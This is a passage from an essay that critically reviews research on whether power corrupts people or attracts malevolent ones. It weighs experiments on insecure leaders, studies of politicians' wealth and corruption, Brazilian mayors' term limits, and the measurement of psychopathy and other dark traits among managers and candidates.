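In one experiment, participants learned that a member of their group was especially good at the puzzle they were about to build. They could make this person the director, the builder or the timer, who only held a stopwatch. Leaders who were high in dominance motivation and whose position was unstable tended to make the skilled member the timer. In a second experiment, such leaders recommended excluding the skilled member and keeping one described as inept. In a third, they had useful clues to pass on to the group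 and withheld most of the best ones.

Leaders whose position was stable shared information freely and showed no tendency to sideline the skilled member, even if they were high in dominance motivation. Leaders low in dominance motivation did not sabotage the group even when their position was unstable, and leaders high in prestige motivation gave the skilled member an influential role. Dominance-motivated leaders in unstable positions also stopped sabotaging the group when it was competing against a rival group, perhaps because a talented subordinate is then more useful than threatening.

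Later experiments found subtler versions of the same behaviour. In *On keeping your enemies close*, Mead and Maner found that leaders high in dominance motivation wanted to stay close to group members who threatened their power. In one experiment, those whose position was unstable placed their chair about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches for similar people in a group of equals. The more threatened they felt, the closer they sat. Maner and Case describe four experiments in which such leaders kept a talented subordinate from making allies, for instance by limiting the person's messages to the others or choosing them a partner with a supposedly incompatible personality. Again, they did so only when they could lose their position.

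Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may be more likely to corrupt than absolute power. The experiments support part of this by showing that a leader who wants to stay in charge may harm the group to hold off a rival, and that removing the threat removes the motive. But stable leaders in these experiments had nothing to gain from giving the best worker a stopwatch. Maner and Case themselves expected these leaders to behave well precisely because their rank didn't conflict with the group's success.

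A better test of secure power would let the leader profit at the group's expense. The money games allowed this, and leaders with more power took more. The two sets of results are compatible, because a leader who is secure has no reason to attack rivals but can still be greedy.

The experiments also bear on whether ruthless contests can make anybody cruel. Only people with high dominance motivation, who wanted authority for its own sake, reacted badly to an unstable position. But leaders who lost their position just had to take another role in a group of students, so the experiments may understate how ruthless ordinary people would become if they had more to fear. Dominance motivation is also different from malevolence, since many decent people like being in charge, and what these leaders did to their groups would have helped anyone who wanted to keep the job.

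### Responsibility and accountability

Power over people can also make someone feel responsible for them. Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The prosocial side of power*, argue that this feeling comes from organisational norms that people in charge should use their power for others' benefit, and from a leader seeing that subordinates depend on him. Feeling responsible for subordinates then leads to solidarity with them.

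Tost and Johnson study structural power, the control that comes with a position. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, distinguished this from psychological power, the feeling of being powerful. The distinction may explain some of the disagreement with earlier research. Experiments that ask people to recall having power involve no real subordinates, so they may leave out what makes people responsible.

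In *When the boss steps up*, Williams, Lopiano and Heller looked at whether bosses shirk unpleasant work. In two field studies, employees with more structural power felt more responsible for their tasks. Both studies were correlational, so the link may exist because companies promote people who already take responsibility.

This is only partly reassuring. If responsibility depends on norms about using power well, it should weaken where those norms are weak or where the leader can rewrite them. If it depends on noticing that people need you, it may not extend to people outside the group. For example, a commander can be devoted to his soldiers and merciless to everyone else. Responsibility can also turn into paternalism when a leader sincerely believes his people need him and treats opposition as a danger to them.

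Accountability restrains a powerful person from outside, by making him answer to someone who can criticise or punish him. The experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky tests this indirectly, because its low-power participants faced a partner who could retaliate. Among them, those in the despised role demeaned their partner no more than those in the admired role, which fits the idea that fear of retaliation restrained them. But the partner's ability to retaliate also made participants feel less powerful, so either the fear or the weaker sense of power could explain the result.

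Groups have long used threats of this kind. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* describes "leveling mechanisms" in the anthropological record, which tribes used to limit a leader's power and which ranged from ridicule and disobedience to desertion, removal and assassination. These may restrain a leader, but they also make his position insecure, and in Maner and Mead's experiments insecurity led dominance-motivated leaders to sabotage their groups.

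The reason a leader might lose his position probably matters. A leader who will lose it for harming people has a reason to treat them well, but one who will lose it to somebody more capable has a reason to get rid of capable people. Maner and Mead's leaders with unstable positions faced the second threat, since their roles could change depending on performance and nobody told them they would lose their position for sabotage. An experiment that varied the two threats separately would test accountability more fairly than one that only made leaders more or less secure.

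### Which findings have held up

The effect of unstable leadership is supported by the most experiments, fourteen in all: Maner and Mead's five, the three on proximity, the four on alliances and two on giving skilled people unsuitable jobs. However, they all come from one circle of collaborators who used much the same set-up each time. Their results show that the effect recurs in that set-up, which is weaker evidence than a successful replication by a sceptical outside team.

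Later studies of helping support the effect of power without status, but they measured a failure to help rather than a readiness to humiliate. Fast and Chen found their effect of felt incompetence with several methods, and DeCelles and her colleagues found theirs in both a survey and an experiment, but each team's repetitions came from a single paper. None of the moderators (the traits or circumstances that change what power does) appears to have been confirmed by a large independent replication of the original study.

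The evidence on communal orientation needs particular caution because it relies on cues that suggest power. *Many Labs 3* found that recalling power had almost no effect on perspective-taking. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records another failed replication, with 265 people, that found no significant difference in empathic concern between the powerful and powerless conditions.

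An average effect of zero could still fit the view that power reveals character, if some people became kinder and others more callous. The example of the supervisors shows how this could happen. But the same explanation could be given for any failed replication, so it needs support from a study that measures the relevant trait in advance and finds people changing in opposite directions.

Such studies have to be large. If power affects half of a sample and leaves the other half unchanged, showing that the halves differ takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size that everyone shares. This is because the researcher has to estimate a separate effect from each half and subtract one from the other. If power moves the two halves in opposite directions by equal amounts, the gap between them is twice as large and the extra participants are unnecessary. A study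 of a few hundred people could therefore detect a strong reversal of the kind Chen and her colleagues proposed, but might easily miss a milder difference in which power corrupts some people and leaves the rest unchanged.

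## Does holding office change politicians and managers?

Liars may be more likely than other people to stand for election, get a party's backing or win votes, so finding more liars among mayors than among bakers would not show that being mayor makes people lie. Comparing veteran mayors with new ones is not much more reliable, because some mayors lose elections, go to prison or give up, and those who remain in office may have been unusual from the start.

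Outside the laboratory, researchers can study candidates who narrowly lost to estimate how politicians would have behaved as private citizens. They can also measure the same politicians or managers before and after they gain power.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

When a candidate wins by four votes out of two thousand, rain on election day could have given the seat to her opponent. She may be greedier than the person she beat, but across hundreds of such races these differences should roughly cancel out. If winners and losers later behave differently as groups, winning is probably the reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in behaviour where a candidate's margin crosses zero.

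The method only covers people in close races, and a mayor who wins by a landslide may respond to power differently. It also compares holding office with losing an election, not with ordinary private life. If losing makes candidates bitter, winners will look kinder even if office hasn't changed them.

In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark and colleagues (2016) compared politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won an earlier election with those who had narrowly lost. The politicians played games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay what others do for you. In a standard game of this kind, one player sends money to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A purely selfish receiver keeps everything. Enemark and colleagues found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

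More reciprocity among politicians doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that power corrupts, because its effect depends on whose favours they return. The same habit that makes a politician keep a promise to a fellow legislator also makes him deliver a contract that somebody paid him for. Enemark and his colleagues list the exchange of public resources for private wealth among the political dealings that need reciprocity. *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, by Armand, Coutts and colleagues, found that leaders in Mozambique whom researchers had observed taking community money were likely to reciprocate bribes in a game.

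It is also unclear whether office changed the Zambian politicians' dispositions or only their incentives. A politician who breaks his word soon runs out of people willing to deal with him, so even a selfish one has a reason to repay favours. If he also repays them in a researcher's game, where his career is not at stake, he has probably formed a habit that doesn't depend on calculation, which would be a real but modest change in how he treats people. But the winners may have suspected that others would hear about a stingy choice, and they had more to lose from that than the losers did.

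*Reciprocity versus Reelection* (Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which elected leaders could be kind to the voters who had put them in office, but doing so might lose them support from the voters they needed next time. In the paper's theoretical model, selfish candidates sometimes imitate reciprocity because it is useful. In the experiment, wanting to win again limited leaders' reciprocity towards their old voters but did not eliminate it. Some people apparently repay a favour even when it hurts their chances of reelection, so not all political reciprocity is calculated.

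Neither study measured malevolence. Someone can repay every favour and still care nothing for people who have no favours to offer, who are often the people a bad ruler hurts most.

### How much money politicians make from office

*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares the wealth of winners and runners-up in Indian state elections, using the asset disclosures that candidates must publish. Winners' assets grew 3–5% a year faster, and the gap remained in close elections. Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner roughly 15–25% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount. The gap was larger in more corrupt states and among politicians who held ministerial posts. Fisman and his colleagues consider this consistent with rent-seeking, in this case using a public position to extract money.

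The figures have some weaknesses. Candidates report their own assets, so bribes that a winner puts in a cousin's name won't appear. Measuring growth requires at least two disclosures, so the comparison excludes politicians who stood only once. Wealth gained in office is also not necessarily stolen, since office can bring a salary and useful contacts.

The figure for ministers is harder to interpret, because a close election makes it nearly random who wins a seat but not who becomes a minister. Ministers may get richer because they control more contracts, or because the greediest winners try hardest to become ministers.

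Studies of other countries have found quite different results. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, used data on every Swedish politician who ran for office between 1991 and 2006. She compared local candidates who barely won a seat with candidates of the same party who barely missed one, so differences between parties can't explain the result. She found no financial return to winning in the short or long run. In a 2025 working paper on Brazil, Bastos used data from more than 10,000 mayoral elections between 2008 and 2024. He found modest returns on average, but returns of 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year where institutions were weak. One of his examples is a mayor convicted of illicit enrichment for putting up a public building on land that he owned and leased to the municipality.

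If holding office made people greedy and greed were enough to make them rich, Swedish winners should have gained too. The simplest explanation for the pattern is that politicians take more where there is more to take and less risk in taking it. This doesn't rule out a change of character, because a Swedish councillor who became greedy in office might find nothing to steal, leaving his income unchanged. Financial records cannot separate what politicians wanted from what they could get away with.

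### Brazilian mayors in their last term

To separate the effects of character from those of incentives, researchers need cases where the incentives change but the job doesn't. Brazil unintentionally created one in 1997, when a constitutional amendment allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term but not a third. First-term mayors therefore have to think about the next election, while second-term mayors usually don't. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery, sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week.

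Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read these audit reports for 476 municipalities. They counted rigged procurement, diversion of public money and payment above the market price as corruption. In one case, the town of Itapetinga received $110,000 for school lunches and issued 16 calls for bids, 12 of which attracted only one bid. The town had posted each call an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to reply in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

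Corruption involved an average of 5.5% of the audited money in the 270 municipalities with first-term mayors and 7.4% in the 206 with second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and between the towns, Ferraz and Finan estimate that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less. That is about $55,000 in an average municipality, which received $2 million in federal money. Corruption was also common under first-term mayors, since auditors found at least one case in 79% of the whole sample.

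Ferraz and Finan explain the gap with a model in which nobody's character changes. Some politicians are honest and never steal. The others come across an illicit gain *r* in their first term, and if they take it, the voters notice the poor results and throw them out. A corrupt mayor therefore takes the money only if

*r* > δ(μ + *E*)

where μ is what he expects to be able to steal in a second term, *E* is the value he puts on being in office, and δ is a number below 1 that reflects his preference for having things sooner. Suppose that a mayor expects to steal $50,000 next term, values the office itself at $30,000 and has a δ of 0.9. He will turn down anything below $72,000 in his first term. In his second term, when no further election is coming, he will take whatever he can get. A town that watched him refuse a $60,000 kickback and then accept the same kickback four years later might well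 conclude that power had corrupted him, when in fact he had been waiting.

Voters also remove some dishonest mayors after one term, so second-term mayors should include a larger share of honest people than first-term mayors. For corruption to rise in the second term anyway, enough dishonest mayors must have behaved well in their first to outweigh this effect.

Because the model assumes fixed characters, it cannot prove that characters are fixed. A mayor who slowly learns to steal, or who slowly stops caring, would also be worse in his second term. Ferraz and Finan tried to rule this out in several ways:

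- They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had equal political experience, and the gap remained.
- They looked at violations that voters are less likely to notice or care about, such as spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. If mayors were becoming less scrupulous in general, these should increase too, but the evidence fitted their prediction that the prospect of re-election would matter less here.
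- They looked at where the gap was largest. It was bigger where elections were competitive, which is hard to explain if mayors simply get worse with time.

The check on hidden violations is the most useful of these for judging character, but it is not very precise. These violations include badly stored medicine and expired school lunches, which may reflect a mayor's competence more than his morals. Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot completely rule out that mayors learn to be corrupt.

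Ferraz and Finan also considered whether second-term mayors were different people to begin with. Having won twice, they might be more able politicians, and ability might help them steal. But the result was the same when the study compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election. It also held when the study compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won in 2000 with towns where he had barely lost to a newcomer.

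Ferraz and Finan found that the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media, but that first- and second-term mayors differed little where there was local media or a public prosecutor. This is a little awkward for the theory, because voters can only punish theft they find out about, so elections might be expected to restrain mayors most where there is a local press. A likely reason for the result is that journalists and prosecutors also restrain mayors in their last term, so the next election adds less. If so, mayors who can't run again still behave better when somebody else can expose or punish them, which again suggests that their behaviour depends mostly on incentives.

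Unlike Maner and Mead's student leaders, the Brazilian mayors behaved better when they might lose their position, probably because the threat came from voters who disliked theft and not from a talented subordinate. However, Ferraz and Finan mention a rival model by Campante, Chor and Do (2009) in which politicians who doubt they will be re-elected steal more, because they expect to have less time to do it.

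The mayors' behaviour therefore seems to result mostly from the removal of restraints. A candidate's record in a lesser office is also a poor guide to his character, since a dishonest mayor and an honest one may seem equally honest for a whole term.

### Personality before and after promotion

The other way to look for change is to follow people over time. Comparing experienced politicians with new ones is a poor substitute, though it can produce interesting results. In *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty*, Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 400 local politicians in West Bengal and ran experiments with them using real money. New male and female politicians had similar attitudes to corruption. Experienced women expressed a stronger distaste for it but behaved more dishonestly in the experiments.

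Time in office may have changed these women, or the women who stayed in politics may have differed from those who left. Either way, the result shows that questionnaires can mislead, since a researcher who asked only about attitudes might have concluded that office makes women more honest.

Most longitudinal research on leaders relies on questionnaires, usually about the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht used an annual German survey of the same people to compare 2,683 who became leaders at work with 33,663 who did not.

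Years before they got the job, the future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious, trusting and willing to take risks than other people, and they felt more in control of their lives. As the promotion approached, they became still more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and their sense of control grew. This was especially true of men. Once they were leaders, their extraversion and willingness to take risks fell again, they became less conscientious, and their self-esteem rose.

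Much of the change therefore came before people gained power, so power can't have caused that part unless they were already responding to the prospect of having it. An ambitious employee might speak up more in meetings because she wants to become a manager. Or employers might promote people who happen to be going through an unusually confident period. In that case, some of the later decline would be a return to normal that would have happened without the promotion. Measuring people only once just before they became leaders and once afterwards would make the whole decline look like an effect of the job.

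The fall in conscientiousness and the rise in self-esteem are more plausibly effects of holding power, but even here the evidence conflicts. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li et al., 2021) also followed people over time, but found that those who became leaders grew more conscientious, and attributed this to the demands of the new role. The two results could both be true, for different jobs or different periods after promotion. Until someone explains why they differ, neither is a safe basis for a claim about leadership in general.

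Incentives are less of a problem in these studies than in the studies of corruption, because people aren't rewarded for giving particular answers in an anonymous survey. But a new role can change how people describe themselves even if their personality stays the same. A manager who spends her days in meetings may call herself sociable because her job involves so much contact with people. Someone who used to finish every task himself may feel less thorough after he starts delegating.

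The changes that Asselmann and her colleagues found were not changes in callousness or cruelty. Higher self-esteem is not narcissism, and lower conscientiousness may only mean that a manager is less tidy. Most of these leaders also had bosses, so their power was limited. The studies are good evidence that people who become leaders differ from others beforehand and that ordinary promotion does not transform them, but they can't show how ten years as head of government would change someone.

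### Hubris syndrome

In *Hubris syndrome: An acquired personality disorder?* (2009), David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders develop a personality disorder because they hold power. They thought it most likely in leaders who had overwhelming success and held power for years with few constraints. Psychiatrists normally expect a personality disorder to appear by early adulthood, so one that began in a prime minister's fifties would be unusual.

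Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms. Seven of them overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, including excessive confidence in one's own judgement, contempt for advice and a disproportionate concern with image. Five belong to the new syndrome alone:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation so closely that its interests and one's own seem identical
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as a royal "we"
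- an unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- letting a broad moral vision replace any thought about cost, practicality or likely results.

A leader meets the criteria for hubris syndrome by showing three symptoms, with at least one from this list of five. Owen and Davidson reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and concluded that a handful had it, including David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain and Margaret Thatcher.

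The threshold for diagnosing hubris syndrome is low. A prime minister who says "we" when she means herself, worries too much about her image and ignores advice would already qualify, and many successful politicians have probably fitted that description at some point. The diagnosis also relies on biographies and memoirs written by people who knew how each career ended. A biographer who sees recklessness and contempt for advice in a failed gamble may see courage in the same conduct when it succeeds. Owen and Davidson add to this problem by listing "hubristic incompetence" as a symptom. Failure itself can then count towards the diagnosis, which makes the reasoning as circular as in the case of the dictator and his massacres.

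A handful of cases would be too few to establish a new disorder even if every diagnosis were right. The cases also lack a proper comparison group. To show that power caused the change, researchers would have to compare these leaders with similar politicians who never reached the top, using raters who did not know what any of them went on to do. Some of the leaders supposedly changed by power may have been just as arrogant before they gained it, when fewer people were writing about them.

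Owen and Davidson expected the symptoms to fade after the leader leaves office. This would fit their view that power causes the syndrome, but a change in character ought to last. A leader's circumstances could produce the same pattern without changing his character. His subordinates want promotion and stop contradicting him, he has survived several crises by trusting his own judgement, and he has no time to meet people who disagree. In that case he would need better advice rather than therapy, because almost anyone would become overconfident with information that bad, and might recover once friends and newspapers started telling him the truth.

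Some researchers have studied leaders' language to avoid the problem of biography. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, including Owen, analysed what three British prime ministers had said in parliament. Two, including Thatcher, were supposed to have had the syndrome, and John Major was the comparison. The researchers looked for changes over time in words that might reflect hubris, such as first-person pronouns and expressions of certainty, and reported some trends they had expected in the supposed cases.

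Transcripts have advantages, since speakers pay little attention to how often they say "I", and nobody can rewrite the record after a lost war. But three speakers is a small sample, and among thousands of words, some will become more frequent by chance. Time in office also changes what a leader has to talk about. A new prime minister answers questions about her predecessor's mistakes, while one in her eighth year has to defend her own decisions, so she has more reason to say "I" and to sound sure.

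Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith used a similar approach to study business leaders in *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (2020), comparing the speech of chief executives regarded as hubristic with that of others. This can help identify how people who seem hubristic talk, but it doesn't show that running a company made them talk that way. To show that, researchers would need recordings of the chief executives before their appointment, and of colleagues who spent the same years on the board without getting the top job.

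Hubris is also different from malevolence. A wildly overconfident leader can still care a great deal about the people he is leading into disaster. Some of the symptoms on Owen and Davidson's list, such as contempt for others, are close to narcissism, but none requires a wish to see anyone suffer.

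## Do malevolent people seek, win and keep power more often than others?

If office changes people's characters only a little, most malevolent leaders were probably malevolent before they took office. This could be true even if malevolent people were no more likely than others to gain power. Some people in any large group have dark traits, so even a parliament chosen by lot would include a few of them.

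A trait can also make someone more likely to seek power but less likely to win or keep it. For example, a reckless person might be more likely than most to stand for parliament, but also more likely to be arrested before the vote.

### How common are dark traits?

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 people to reach the 4.5% estimate of psychopathy mentioned earlier. The margin of error runs from 1.6% to 7.9%, and the rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. Much of that range comes from the choice of test. Studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or one of its versions gave the lower estimate of 1.2%, while all other methods gave a combined rate of 5.4%.

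A PCL-R assessor interviews the person, consults files and other sources, and scores 20 items for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Because the checklist's developers worked with prisoners, the items include juvenile delinquency and breaking the terms of parole. A callous manager who has never been in trouble with the law will score low on those items and may fall below the cut-off.

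Most of the other studies used questionnaires, and several set the cut-off relative to an average person's score. One common scale gives the average person 50 points and adds 10 for each standard deviation above that. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of the comparison group will score above 65 and about 2% above 70, however kind or cruel the group is. The researcher's choice of cut-off therefore largely determines how many people in the comparison group count as psychopaths. The result is informative only when another group exceeds the cut-off more often.

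The combined rate of psychopathy was 12.9% in samples from organisations, compared with 1.9% in community samples. The organisational figure is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to the top, because it rests on three studies with a total of 668 people, many of whom had little power. One study covered 204 workers at an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them low-level employees. Another covered 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, of whom 21% had clinically significant psychopathic traits, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Why supply chain managers are psychopaths*. That is about three times the rate a bell curve would give for the study's cut-off score of 65.

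Reports that one in five executives is a psychopath have similarly weak support. The figure describes supply professionals, who are not necessarily executives, and the headlines ignored the difference. Retraction Watch (2018) reports that a journal retracted a 2016 review that had suggested the figure. The senior author said that she had paraphrased another student's dissertation by mistake, so the retraction does not show that anybody's data were wrong. The combined estimate also uses a different publication, not the retracted review.

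The third study is the only one of the three whose sample consisted entirely of managers and executives. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) used the PCL-R to assess 203 Americans and found that about 4% reached the cut-off. That is roughly eight people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The participants' companies had picked them for management training, so they may not have been typical managers. A response quoted in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath* makes this point and adds that the 4% cannot be generalised to managers, chief executives or the financial industry.

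A rate of 4% would make managers about three times as likely to be psychopaths as adults in general, 1.2% of whom reach the cut-off. Some of that difference arises because 78% of the managers were men, who are more likely to be psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues found a rate of 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women. With those figures, a group that is 78% male should have a rate about a quarter higher than a group with equal numbers of men and women, even if companies ignored personality when choosing managers.

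Some estimates are much higher. In *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, the political scientist Brian Klaas says that psychopaths are between four and a hundred times as common among leaders as among the public, and that some of the best studies, which he does not name, put the figure nearer 25. With a baseline of 1.2%, 25 times as many would be 30% of leaders, about twice the 15.7% measured with the PCL-R among male prisoners in North America. A hundred times as many would be 120% of leaders, which is impossible. The larger multiples are possible only with a much lower baseline, and when the baseline is close to zero, a few cases can produce a very large ratio.

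Counting psychopaths also hides differences among people below the cut-off, who probably include most callous leaders. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study of six chief executives involved in some of the largest frauds in history. All six had Machiavellian tendencies and their PCL-R scores were above the population average, but none reached the threshold for psychopathy.

D avoids this problem because it is a matter of degree. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of the people who have taken the D questionnaire on its creators' website average 4 or more out of 5, meaning they roughly agree with the dark statements and disagree with the kind ones. More than two million people have taken it, but they were curious about how dark they are and may differ from everyone else. In a long-running German household survey, which does not depend on such curiosity, over 12%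 of respondents in 2021 leaned towards agreeing that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

### Do malevolent people want power more?

Klaas describes a formula from the political scientist G. S. Black for deciding whether to run for office:

*u* = *PB* − *C*

Here *P* is the chance of winning, *B* is the benefit of winning and *C* is the cost of running. A person runs if *u* is above zero.

Suppose two people each value a seat at 100, put the burden of a campaign (*C*) at 20, and have a 10% chance of winning. The first judges her chance correctly, expects 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and doesn't run. The second, a narcissist, thinks his chance is 40%, expects 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, and runs. A callous person may run because he doesn't mind what the campaign does to his family, so his *C* is lower.

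But *B* includes anything a candidate values about office. Someone who desperately wants to reduce child poverty may value a seat as much as someone who enjoys giving orders. The formula suggests that people who run will be unusually confident or unusually determined, which describes some narcissists and some reformers.

Studies that ask people directly about their desire for power find that it is linked to dark traits. *What is malevolence?* cites a study by Houston (2019) in which all four traits of the dark tetrad were associated with a stronger desire for power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. It also cites evidence that narcissists are more willing to engage in office politics and think they are better at it. Some studies have linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but sadists also tend to have the other dark traits, which might explain the link.

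Part of the connection between narcissism and wanting power comes from the questionnaires. Many measures of narcissism ask whether people like having authority over others, so a high score partly reflects a desire for power. This overlap alone would produce some correlation with other measures of wanting power. People who want power also don't always try to get it.

Carnahan and McFarland's volunteers did apply, but only for a short paid experiment. Candidates for public office provide a better test of who seeks power.

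### Are political candidates darker than other people?

Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, invited all 3,842 candidates in six German state elections to take a survey and received 1,632 usable responses. The survey measured D with six statements, such as "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it". Candidates rated each from 1 to 5. The average was 2.50, which Maier and colleagues note is about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than the average in a study of German students.

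*What is malevolence?* cites the gap as evidence that politicians have higher levels of dark traits. The difference would be large. The standard deviation among the candidates was 0.70, so the average candidate would score as high on dark traits as a student between 0.7 and 1 standard deviations above the student average.

However, the students and the candidates answered different questions. The students took questionnaires of 16 to 70 items. Maier and colleagues wanted a short, inoffensive set for the candidates, because politicians might abandon a survey that asked about cruelty. People agree more with milder statements. In the international D data, 14.5% of people strongly agreed that it's wise to keep information you can use against people later, which was one of the candidates' six statements. Only 6.4% strongly agreed with a statement the candidates weren't given, that they would like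 to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. A candidate and a student with the same character could therefore get different average scores.

All six statements on the candidates' version are also dark, while the longer questionnaires include kind ones, such as finding it hard to see someone suffer. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises their score on the candidates' version. On the longer questionnaires, agreeing with the kind statements partly offsets this effect. The short and longer questionnaires also don't measure quite the same thing. Among local councillors who answered both kinds, the correlation was 0.66, so more than half of the variation in one was unrelated to the other.

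The gap between candidates and students would probably be wider if they were the same age. In *Age and Gender Differences in Socially Aversive (“Dark”) Personality Traits*, a study of 12,501 people, Hartung, Bader and colleagues found that D was lower in older groups. The candidates were 45 on average, a couple of decades older than most students. Maier and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old candidate scores about 0.30 points lower than a 20-year-old one, or roughly 0.1 lower for every two decades. Candidates of the students' age would therefore probably have scored about 0.1 higher. The effect of age might be larger, since Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which average D fell by a third of a standard deviation in four years.

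Sex explains little of the gap between candidates and students. Hartung and colleagues found higher scores among men, and two thirds of the candidates were men, but male and female candidates differed by only 0.09 points. Even if every student had been a woman, sex would explain about 0.06 points of the gap.

The students may also be an unusual comparison group. People who chose to take the German versions of the D questionnaire averaged between 2.12 and 2.19, so the candidates scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher, or about half a standard deviation. The candidates and these respondents still answered different questions.

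More than half of the candidates did not reply, and sitting members of parliament were less likely to reply than challengers. Candidates from two parties on the right were also less likely to reply, and since right-leaning candidates scored somewhat higher on average, the survey may understate candidates' scores overall. Candidates with a lot to hide may have ignored the survey, and some may have handed it to their staff. Of those who replied, 38% stood for small parties with no seats in parliament. The survey therefore mostly covers people who sought power and did not get it.

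Candidates may well be more malevolent than other people, but the size of the gap is unknown. A sensible next step would be to put the same six statements to voters of the same age, sex and education as the candidates. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from the questions rather than from a real difference in malevolence between candidates and voters.

Maier and colleagues also compare their candidates with 49 top politicians from 22 countries, whom experts had rated at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. On that scale the candidates' 2.50 becomes 1.50, which is more than a full point lower, though the paper describes them as only somewhat lower. Either top politicians have much darker personalities than state candidates, or experts judge politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves.

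### Do they win it?

Several surveys have found more dark traits among people who already have power. Sanz-García and colleagues describe a survey of more than 3,300 people by Lilienfeld and colleagues (2014), in which managers scored higher on psychopathic traits than non-managers. The psychologist Kevin Dutton listed chief executives among the ten British professions with the highest levels of psychopathic traits, although his list also included priests and chefs, who are not usually considered ruthlessly ambitious. But nobody measured the chief executives before they had the job, so power may have changed them.

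The same difficulty affects many of the studies combined in the two main meta-analyses. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva and colleagues, 2015) found that narcissists were somewhat more likely than others to become leaders or to strike people as leaders, mostly because they were more extraverted. On average, they were no better at leading. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Men tended to be rewarded for these tendencies and women punished for them.

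A panel that promotes a narcissist because he talks confidently is rewarding his extraversion rather than his malevolence, and would have promoted an equally talkative person who was kind. The result still shows how narcissists can gain power without anybody wanting a narcissist. It also suggests that the method of selection matters. *What is malevolence?* describes evidence that people who exaggerate their own qualities make a good first impression, and that narcissists can lose favour once others notice what they are like. A narcissist should therefore do better in a job interview than in a vote among people who have worked with him for ten years.

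A trait may also be more common among leaders simply because people who have it seek power more often. If half of narcissists but only a quarter of other people applied for management jobs, and one applicant in ten succeeded regardless of personality, 5% of narcissists would become managers, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. To learn whether dark traits help people win power, researchers have to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants.

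Anderson and colleagues (2020) report two longitudinal studies in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. The studies measured people's personalities before they started their careers, and their power at work more than a decade later. Disagreeable people had no more power than agreeable ones, whereas extraverts had more than introverts.

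Anderson and colleagues also found that the disagreeable people were more aggressive and domineering at work, which went with gaining power, but less generous and cooperative, which went with gaining less. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out. This would explain why people remember the bully who got promoted. The bullying may have helped him, and the colleagues whose bad temper held them back are easier to forget.

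Disagreeableness is close to malevolence, though not the same. According to Hartung and colleagues, the two ordinary personality traits nearest to D are low agreeableness and low honesty-humility. The finding on disagreeableness is also consistent with the German panel study, in which people who later became leaders were more trusting than others years before their promotion. Together, that finding and the panel study are the best evidence on who wins power in ordinary careers, because they rule out that power had already changed the people being measured.

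Callousness might help some people gain power even if its average effect is zero. If aggression helps and a lack of generosity hurts, the people most likely to rise would be those who can bully rivals while appearing generous to everyone else. That takes self-control, and impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up in prison or homeless. If impulsive psychopaths fail and controlled ones succeed, a study that combines them could find no effect of psychopathy. Nobody seems to have measured the two groups separately before their careers began and then followed them to see who gained great power.

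If selfish and manipulative people reach power as often as others do, workplaces are not filtering them out.

The German candidates allow a rough comparison of election winners and losers. Winners scored about 0.13 points lower on dark traits than losers, after Maier and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, political views and whether candidates already had a seat. The difference almost disappeared when they also adjusted for basic traits such as agreeableness and honesty. They conclude that darker candidates are not more successful. That seems right, but the second adjustment is hard to interpret. Low honesty is a large part of what D means, so this adjustment compares candidates who differ in darkness but are equally honest, while voters choose among candidates whose honesty varies.

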